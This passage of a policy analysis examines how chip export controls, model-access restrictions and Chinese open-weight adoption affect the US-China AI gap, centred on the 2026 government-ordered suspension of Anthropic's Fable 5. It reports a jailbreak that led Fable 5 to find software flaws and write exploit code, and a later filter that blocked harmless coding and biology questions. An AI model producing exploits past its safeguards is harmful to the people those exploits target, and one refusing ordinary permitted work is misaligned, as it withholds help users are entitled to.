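The main rival explanation for China's smaller supply of compute is that its companies spend less on AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that five large American technology companies would spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and China's major companies $102 billion. The American figure is 7.5 times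 as large, so China would probably have much less compute even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

If the gap in training compute would have matched the gap in spending without the controls, it would be about 7.5-fold instead of sixteenfold. By this rough estimate, the controls about double the compute gap. That adds a little over two months to the lag if effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, or between three and four months at the slower growth that the Institute for Progress's figures imply. The true effect could be larger, because companies that can't buy chips have less reason to spend, or smaller, because Beijing's own import limits account for some of the shortage.

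If chips matter this much, Chinese companies with more of them should make better models, but the record is mixed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is behind some of the largest Chinese projects abroad, and its Seed model was the top Chinese entry on Arena in March 2026. But Moonshot, a far smaller company, had the best Chinese model on the ECI for most of that month. If small developers consistently beat better-equipped ones, that would count against the supporters' case.

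Supporters also claim that strict enforcement would hurt China more, which is easier to believe. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggling and foreign rental provide just over half of China's compute. Losing both sources would roughly double the American compute advantage and add two to three months to the lag, if the remaining compute were spread evenly among developers. The loss could be much worse for a developer that depends on rental, like Moonshot. The claim would look wrong if Chinese developers lost these sources but quickly replaced them with Chinese chips, or if their models kept pace without replacements.

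### Have the controls backfired?

Critics argue that a shortage of chips has made Chinese developers more efficient. Chan's examples include models that use only some of their parameters for each token, DeepSeek's method for handling long texts with less computation, and Moonshot's use of 4-bit numbers, which take up less memory. He thinks Chinese developers rely on such methods largely out of necessity.

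But American developers can use published methods, and Chan notes that they are also moving to 4-bit numbers. To show that the controls backfired, critics would need evidence that Chinese developers build more capable models than American developers with the same compute, and that the controls widened that difference. If developers with plenty of chips adopted the same methods at the same time, scarcity probably wasn't the cause.

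The argument that export controls sped up China's own chipmaking is stronger. Chan reports that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese companies had 41% by 2025. Market share alone proves little, because it would rise if Nvidia left, even if Chinese factories made no more chips. But Huawei's output is also growing, from about 800,000 chips in 2025 to an expected 1.5 million in 2026. China had a national plan to build its own chip industry from 2014, so the controls sped up an existing effort.

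DeepSeek is the critics' best-known example, but its early experience with Huawei's chips was poor. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western chips and that using Huawei's had delayed training of its next model. DeepSeek has since been moving its software to Huawei's system. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, which is roughly the size of Horinger, and would make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

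A large order shows only that DeepSeek expects the chips to be useful; they could still be worse than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because Chinese software is unreliable and poorly documented. The critics' case would be much stronger if a developer trained a model close to the American frontier entirely on Chinese chips, but MiniMax's M4, built for Huawei's chips, is still far from that frontier. If Huawei's output stalls once its foreign parts run out, the controls will have held back Chinese chipmaking more than they stimulated it.

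The controls can slow China now and strengthen its chip industry later, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chan expects both effects. ServerNews reports that Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, likewise said the rental rule would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of alternatives.

### Why a steady lag doesn't settle the argument

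The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had without them. Only the actual lag can be observed. Suppose it stays at five months for two years. Without the controls, it might have fallen to two months, which would mean the controls worked. It might have stayed at five because Chinese companies had less money anyway. Or it might have grown to seven, if the scarcity caused by the controls really did push developers to find better methods.

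There is no good baseline for judging the effect of the controls, because Epoch AI's ECI series starts in January 2023, three months after the first broad controls. China still had the chips it had bought earlier and could legally buy the H800, so the sharp fall in the lag during 2024 doesn't show that the controls failed. A flat lag since then may not be due to the controls either, since imitation becomes harder as a follower gets closer.

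An effect of two to four months would also be hard to detect, because the choice of test or counting rule can change the estimated lag by as much. The effect would be easier to detect if the controls slowed the growth of China's compute instead of reducing it once. If the American compute advantage doubled every year, China's lag would grow by about two months a year at fiftyfold annual growth, and the added lag would soon exceed the measurement error.

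The rental rule is the closest thing so far to a test of how export controls affect the gap, because it could remove a large source of compute within a few months. Any effect on released models should start to appear around the middle of 2027. A late Kimi K4 would not be enough to show that the rule caused the delay, because Reuters' sources say that better defences against distillation have already slowed Moonshot. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare developers that lost different amounts of compute.

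## What happens when a government or company restricts access to a finished model?

Restricting a finished model cuts off customers immediately but does much less to stop rivals from building their own. The main test so far came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for 18 days. The shutdown may have led some customers to switch to Chinese open-weight models, though those models were already gaining users fast.

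### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly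 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the Amazon report described nothing that a Chinese model couldn't already do. But these are Anthropic's own tests of a single report, and officials may have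 worried more about what the next jailbreak would allow.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control agency BIS, told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said CAISI is the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

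The order may have followed earlier requests to Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

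Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick was the first to apply that regulation to all foreigners worldwide.

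Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the Commerce Department might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the regulations already exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. So the possibility of extraction has not been enough to trigger that rule in the past.

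An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit, so the case may never produce a ruling on whether access is an export.

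### The terms of the return

The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. According to Bove, the list had over 100 companies and agencies. On 30 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

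In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no right of appeal.

On 30 June, only approved American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to other partners, including foreign ones. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, sending them to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also found the model refusing basic biology questions. Fable 5 could therefore have scored lower on a test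 in July than on the same test in early June, even though the underlying model was the same.

After a government request, OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first, DW reports, and it released the model more widely in July. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of a model if they don't follow that process.

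The June order barely affected the backward-looking lag, because analysts count from Fable 5's release on 9 June. It could have affected the rankings much more. If the government had kept Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol off the market for a few more weeks, Kimi K3 would have launched as the highest-ranked model available to the public, even though neither country's ability to build such a model would have changed.

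Regular 30-day government reviews would have a smaller but more lasting effect, cutting about a month from the public lag if only American models had to wait.

### Company rules on country and ownership

Developers restricted access by geography long before the government did. OpenAI began blocking its developer service in China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate.

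Ownership rules and nationality rules exclude different people. A Canadian engineer in Toronto could use Claude under Anthropic's policy but not Fable 5 under the Commerce order. An American-incorporated subsidiary of a Chinese company, staffed by Americans, would satisfy the nationality rule but not the ownership rule.

Ownership is also easier to check, because a developer can ask a business customer for registration documents but often can't see who is behind a particular request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign employees may reach a model through sales software or coding tools that automatically send it requests.

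Rules like these make access harder for a determined rival but don't end it. The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began more than half a year after the ownership rule came in. Chinese-owned businesses that followed the rule probably lost more access than the developers Anthropic was most worried about.

### Did customers turn to Chinese models?

Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The order can't have caused the release, since training and testing a model takes far longer than a day, but it may have helped GLM-5.2 find users. Vercel, a company that hosts software and AI services, told CNBC that daily use of GLM-5.2 grew about 27-fold in its first full week and the number of customers about 80-fold, Quartz (2026) reports. No other model Vercel tracked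 in 2026 had grown as fast. Fable 5 was unavailable for all of that week, but these multiples are a poor measure of how many customers switched, because a new model starts with almost no users.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing models, has longer records. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* analyzed a year of its data and found that Chinese models took a lasting lead around 19 March, 12 weeks before the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they had led for 30 straight weeks as of 22 November, so that run began in the week of 27 April. Both dates are well before GLM-5.2.

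The table also draws on ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025), which describes a study of OpenRouter's traffic, and on eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Period | Customers | Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | US companies | 4.5% | Quartz |
| 2025 | All | 13% on average | ARY News |
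| 8 February to early July 2026 | US companies | Over 30% every week, peak 46% | Quartz |
| First week of July 2026 | US companies | 63% | eWeek |
| July 2026 | All | Nearly two-thirds | Journal du Net |
| 16–22 November 2026 | All | At least 53% | Yicai Global |

The jump from 46% to 63% may not be a response to the shutdown, even though it looks like one, because the two figures come from different analyses and may not count the same customers or models. Some of the increase may also have come from DeepSeek, which released V4 in late April and became the most-used developer on OpenRouter in June. Its models, like other Chinese ones, are much cheaper. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones.

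If the shutdown had been the main cause, the Chinese share should have dropped once Fable 5 came back on 1 July. There is no sign of a large drop, but this doesn't rule out an effect, because customers who feared another shutdown might have stayed away. Separate figures for American and foreign customers before and after the order would be more informative, because a lasting loss of trust should be greater among foreigners, whom the order targeted. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was shut down, so few businesses can have depended on it.

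*Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive partners. This is plausible, particularly because the order treated Britain and Canada the same way as China. But marketplace usage figures can't show whether allied governments have changed what they buy.

### How much of the market is that?

OpenRouter's figures overstate the Chinese lead in some ways. They exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as well as use of those companies' consumer apps. Yicai's totals also appear to cover only the nine most-used models, which processed about 130 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens. Chinese models led by almost six to one within those nine, but American models could have processed many of the other 80 trillion tokens.

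A share of tokens is also different from a share of spending. If Chinese models handled 60% of the tokens at a quarter of the American price, they would earn only about 27% of the revenue. Yicai says that American and other non-Chinese models remain highly competitive for high-value paid tasks. On the other hand, OpenRouter's data don't include usage by companies that run downloaded Chinese models on their own machines.

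Downloads show a similar rise. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. But about three-quarters of all downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far from the frontier. Automated software also downloads the same files repeatedly.

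Scientific papers give a better idea of who is using the models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Of the 2026 papers that used only one model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and about 60% of those used a Chinese one.

Most of that enthusiasm is within China. After adjusting for differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Academics may choose differently from businesses, and papers appear months after the work is done. But the gap between the two groups is a good reason not to treat a global total as a measure of foreign dependence on China.

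### Why China gives its models away

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to release their weights, and the government has industrial ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes two ways wide use could lead to better AI. In the first, free weights and low prices attract users, whose improvements help developers build the next model. This especially helps developers who are short of chips. In the second, factories, robots and delivery networks that use AI produce specialised data that American developers would struggle to get.

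China's government supports both. In August 2025, the State Council made widespread adoption of AI the central goal of its "AI+" plan, and some local governments cut electricity prices for data centres by up to half. Luong leaves open whether China chose this strategy or had to adopt it because of the chip controls.

The feedback is weaker than it sounds for models that foreigners download. A German company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba no data or money, and helps Alibaba only if it publishes its improvements or its engineers later pay for another Alibaba service. The industrial loop could be stronger, but Luong presents it as an advantage that may build up over time, and data from a factory floor won't necessarily help a model write software or prove theorems.

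Giving away weights also makes it harder to charge for a model, because other companies can host it and undercut its developer. But DeepSeek raised prices for its latest flagship models in mid-August and still led OpenRouter in October, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### Second thoughts in Beijing and Washington

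Chinese officials have held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to Chinese models, partly because of worries about American models such as Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Just over a week after that report, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at a conference in Shanghai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who concluded that this settled the matter. Webster notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

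In October, China surprised its AI industry by proposing new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the power to stop exports but doesn't want to use it now. Chinese developers have only partly retreated from open releases. Alibaba has kept some Qwen models closed and MiniMax has made an exception for its Cyber edition, but Moonshot still releases its weights.

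Washington has also considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in the United States. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists whether to do so among the main questions facing American policymakers in July. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed a letter supporting open models that month.

An open model would be much harder for either government to withdraw than a closed one. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because every request went through its service. Nobody can do that to GLM-5.2, because anyone may already have a copy. Washington could still bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or bar American cloud companies from hosting them, and Beijing could stop the next generation of Chinese models from being released abroad.

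### Using a model and being able to build one

A company that downloads a model's weights can run the model and adapt it to new tasks. It doesn't get the training data, the chips or the experience from thousands of failed experiments that went into making the model. Every European company can download GLM-5.2, but that doesn't give Europe a developer that could have trained it.

Restricting access to a finished model mostly affects who can use it. It affects others' ability to build their own models mainly by preventing them from distilling it, and the June order did this only briefly. Still, Fable 5 was switched off for about half of the short time between its release and Kimi K3's, which makes it even less likely that Fable 5 contributed much to K3.

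The order could also have slowed the leader. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its best models for two weeks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. If many did, China would gain people who know how to build frontier models, which would affect the development lag more than a few weeks' access to one.

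A country can therefore gain users while falling further behind the frontier. In November, Chinese models handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens, while the best open-weight Chinese model was well behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Many customers don't need the best model and would rather pay less.

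## How could the causes be told apart?

No published study has separated the causes of the narrowing, and public data are too sparse to explain a change of one or two months. But each cause would leave different evidence. Each row of the table shows what to expect if one cause alone had shortened the public lag. The internal lag is the time between the two countries' best models, released or not.

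| Only cause | Public lag | Internal lag | Follower's private-test scores | Follower's training compute | Does the follower lead in new areas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld models | Falls | Stays the same | No unusual change | No unusual change | No |
| Independent catch-up | Falls | Falls | Rise along with public scores | May stay flat | Sometimes |
| Distillation | Falls | Falls, but may grow again if the leader stops releasing | Rise more slowly than public scores | Low for the scores reached | Rarely |
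| Looser chip supply | Falls after a delay | Falls after a delay | Rise along with public scores | Rises | Sometimes |
| Test error | Falls | Stays the same | Don't keep up with public scores | No unusual change | Only on the flawed tests |

Withheld models and test error both shorten the public lag without bringing the developers closer together. Private tests help distinguish these two causes, because a follower that has only learned familiar questions should do worse on unseen ones. A looser chip supply is the only cause that must involve more compute.

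Independent catch-up and distillation are much harder to tell apart. Both shorten the internal lag and let a follower reach a given score with less compute than the leader used. They differ mainly in which skills improve and whether the follower is ever first at anything. The causes can also reinforce one another, since a developer with more chips can train on more of a rival's outputs.

### Correcting for release delays

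The simplest method is to add the leader's release delay to the public lag and subtract the follower's. This requires knowing when each side's model was ready, at both the start and the end of the period, and developers seldom publish these dates.

Without the dates, analysts can still calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest answers that fit the plausible delays. Here is an example with invented numbers. The public lag falls from seven months to five in a year. The leader's delay is between one and two months at the start of the year and between two and four at the end. The follower waits half a month both times, so its delay cancels out:

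fall in development lag = fall in public lag − increase in leader's delay

The leader's delay may have stayed at two months, in which case the development lag fell by two months. Or the delay may have risen from one month to four, in which case the lag grew by one month.

Test error widens the range. If each public lag could be wrong by a month in either direction and the two errors are independent, the difference between the lags has an error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 months.

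| Step | Lowest estimate of convergence | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Public lag falls from 7 months to 5 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Allow for unknown release delays | −1 month | 2 months |
| Allow for test error as well | −2.4 months | 3.4 months |

If the headline figure is "two months closer", the follower may therefore really have gained more than three months, gained nothing, or fallen further behind. The middle of the range is a gain of half a month, but the method gives no reason to think the middle is more likely than the ends. Bounds reflect what is unknown, but their main weakness is that they are often too wide to be useful.

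A constant bias in the tests cancels out. But if the tests overstate the follower's position by one month at first and by two months later, because its developers have learned to train for them, the whole range moves down by a month.

With these margins, the whole range is above zero only if the public lag falls by more than 4.4 months. China's public lag on the ECI fell by about ten months in 2024 and early 2025. It still fell by about seven months after corrections for GPT-4 and o1 that are too large, so some of that convergence was probably real. No fall on the ECI since then has reached 4.4 months.

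### How much does compute explain?

Economists use growth accounting to divide a country's growth into the parts due to labour, to capital and to everything else. The same method can divide a gain in test scores into a part due to training compute and a remainder. Mertens and colleagues did this with the regression

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

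They aimed to explain differences between models, but the coefficient can also be applied to a gap that changes over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's odds of a correct answer fall from six times the follower's to four times, while its compute advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. The gap in log-odds shrinks by ln(6/4), or 0.41. The change in compute accounts for 0.79 × log₁₀(2), or 0.24, which is 59% of the narrowing.

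That percentage is very uncertain. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, so the 95% interval for compute's share runs from about 31% to 86%. For the larger models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues estimate a coefficient of 0.47, which lowers the share to 35%.

The part that compute doesn't explain can't be credited to independent catch-up, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of a developer's own technique. A developer that distils well would look the same as one that invents good methods. The estimates for individual developers are also imprecise. OpenAI appears to get about ten times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and DeepSeek appears to get 2.3 times as much, but the standard error for OpenAI is almost as large as the estimate.

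Individual models vary even more. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after adjusting for compute, date and developer. One unusually efficient model could therefore be mistaken for progress across a whole country.

The regression also assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that this roughly holds for the choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) but not for the switch to the Transformer, which helped large training runs more. If many improvements favour large runs, growth accounting will overstate compute's contribution.

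We can do a rough version of the exercise with real data for Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's updated R1, from May 2025, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives it an ECI of 142.2. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148.2. If 14 ECI points correspond to a fiftyfold increase in effective compute, the extra training compute accounts for only about 1.3 of the six points. Better algorithms, better data, distillation and training towards the tests would have to explain the rest.

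Nobody outside the American companies can do the same for their models. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "speculative" and gives none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also lacks good data on developers' total compute budgets. Epoch AI says the compute trend is harder to interpret because developers were all racing to work out reasoning models in this period, which improved efficiency far more than most innovations do.

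A model's price is a poor substitute for compute data. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a low price can come from efficient engineering, commercial strategy or public support, and that outsiders have too little information to tell these causes apart.

### Before and after a restriction

An event study compares a measure before and after an event. It needs a precise date, frequent measurements and a good estimate of what would have happened without the event. AI scores rise after almost any date, so a rise after a restriction shows very little by itself about the restriction's effect.

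A common argument against chip controls relies on the progress Chinese models have made under them, which doesn't show how fast those models would have improved with free access to chips. Lawfare notes that the gap narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions, and suggests that trying to preserve the lead may have sped up its loss. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, likewise reports that successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips preceded gains in benchmark performance.

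DeepSeek released R1 seven weeks after the rule of 2 December 2024, and China's lag on the ECI fell to its lowest level. But DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, so the model is better evidence about the older rules than about the new one. Judging the new rule over such a short window would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest that tighter controls helped China at once.

Restrictions take time to affect models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights it has already trained. Trade also responds slowly. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found that other countries' sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose after American controls, but the increase became clear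 only after about eight months.

Buyers may also act before a rule takes effect. Huawei stockpiled chip parts and high-bandwidth memory ahead of the controls, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Stockpiling makes a rule look weak in its first year, and the rule's effect can then appear suddenly when the stock runs out. An analyst should therefore measure from when companies first expected the rule and follow models for at least a year afterwards, although a longer window includes more unrelated events.

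Some analysts try to infer the cause from a change in pace. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, and tentatively considered whether large-scale distillation began then. scaling01 has little confidence in this estimate, and American agencies say the distillation campaigns began earlier, by late 2024. A change in pace can also have many other causes.

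### Comparing China with other followers

A comparison group can show what would have happened without a restriction. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Suppose China's lag grows from six months to eight after a new chip rule, while the lag of France's Mistral, which faces no chip restrictions, grows from nine months to ten. The estimated effect of the rule is two months minus one, or one month of added lag.

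The two groups can start with different lags, but the method assumes that those lags would have changed by the same amount without the rule. This assumption is hard to believe for any follower available for comparison.

Mistral has unrestricted access to chips but was about three months further behind than China in May 2025. Lack of money could slow Mistral in a year when Chinese budgets grow, and the calculation would then understate the chip rule's harm to China. South Korean firms also have access to American chips, but no published series tracks their lag.

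American open-weight developers have chips and money, but they don't always try to reach the frontier with their open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an Alibaba model released 11 days earlier took 4.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI scores the Alibaba model five points higher. OpenAI could have used far more compute, but it kept its best work for its closed models. Epoch AI also recounts that Meta has changed its mind more than once about whether to release weights. The American open-weight lag may therefore change because of company strategy, even if access to chips stays the same.

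Synthetic control is meant to build a better comparison from several imperfect ones, by weighting the comparison developers so that their average closely followed China's path before the rule. It needs a long record from before the rule, so it can't be used for the October 2022 controls, which predate the ECI series. The rental rule of November 2026 has nearly four years of earlier scores. But if every other follower is further behind than China, no weighted average of them can match China's lag.

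Synthetic difference-in-differences avoids that problem, since it matches changes over time and allows a constant difference in level. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) applies it to data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub has many countries and programmers to compare, but only a few AI developers are near the frontier.

All these designs also assume that the restriction doesn't affect the comparison group, which is doubtful here. If chip controls push Chinese developers to publish more efficient methods, Mistral can use those methods too. That would shrink Mistral's lag and make the controls look more harmful to China than they were. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may also go to other followers, with the same result.

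Comparing Chinese developers with one another may work better. Under the rental rule, developers that trained mostly on rented foreign chips should slow down more than those that relied on chips in China. Analysts would have to measure how much each developer relied on rented foreign chips before the rule, because developers can change suppliers afterwards. They would also have to account for slowdowns among the other developers, because those that lost their rented chips would compete with them for chips in China.

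### Studies of export controls

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-designed study of how export controls affect Chinese innovation, but it covers an older rule. In 2006 the US proposed restricting 77 categories of product with possible military uses, then dropped 18 after a review. The study compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

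The restricted firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their total imports of those products fell by 55.4%, so other suppliers made up only part of the loss. The firms also raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patents related to the controlled products more than quadrupled among their Chinese suppliers.

The dropped products make a convincing comparison group because officials had seriously considered restricting them. The match isn't perfect, since officials dropped products partly for having less military relevance, but other matching methods gave similar results. The finding supports the claim that controls stimulate innovation, but more patents don't show that a firm kept up with its foreign rivals. The finding also may not carry over to AI, because many of the products were probably easier to replace than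 advanced AI chips.

Bonnet and colleagues used monthly trade data to compare controlled products with uncontrolled ones after four rounds of chip controls between 2020 and 2023. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, while exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66.2%. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

The 21% figure is a poor measure of how many AI chips China lost. Trade statistics put advanced and ordinary chips in the same categories, and TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan, so many of them never appear in American export figures. The result for equipment is more relevant because it suggests China responded to the controls by building up its own chip industry. It also shows how far the effects can spread to countries a researcher might have used for comparison.

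*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying AI itself. It counts how often programmers copied projects on GitHub in the five weeks before and after four American policy events from August 2022 to December 2024. Weekly copies of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra copy per project every eight weeks.

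They then subtracted the same difference for projects unrelated to language models. This triple difference removes the effect of anything that made Chinese programmers busier in general, such as a holiday in the United States.

The study's method of identifying Chinese programmers is weak. It counts any activity through the 17th hour of the day as Chinese and anything later as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours would include Europe's whole working day and the American morning. The choice of events is also questionable. One of them, the CHIPS and Science Act, mainly subsidised American chipmaking. Another, the December 2024 rule, came only three weeks before DeepSeek released V3, so interest in V3 could have raised the count of language-model projects even if the rule had no effect. Above all, copying code measures interest, and Jin and colleagues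 don't estimate how the controls affected the ability of Chinese models.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers wrote relatively more papers on efficient computing after the controls of October 2022, which fits the idea that scarcity changed their priorities. But the comparison is based on paper counts, and China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly, so some increase was likely on any topic.

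Other studies, including *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), have applied similar methods to companies' finances. Money matters to AI development, but estimating a firm's lag in months from its accounts would require several more assumptions.

### Studies of blocked access

Blocking a model in a country may not stop people there from using it. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, for example. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy trained a program to recognise wording typical of ChatGPT, such as frequent use of "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of scientific papers posted online. By August 2023, about 12.6% of papers showed signs of ChatGPT, and scientists' use was 7.7% higher in restricted countries than elsewhere.

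ChatGPT use may be higher in restricted countries because scientists there don't write in English at home and so have more use for it. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. More than 80% of the papers from restricted countries came from China, so the result is mostly about China. It still means that a study of a block can badly underestimate the effect of losing a model, because many of the people it counts as blocked still have access.

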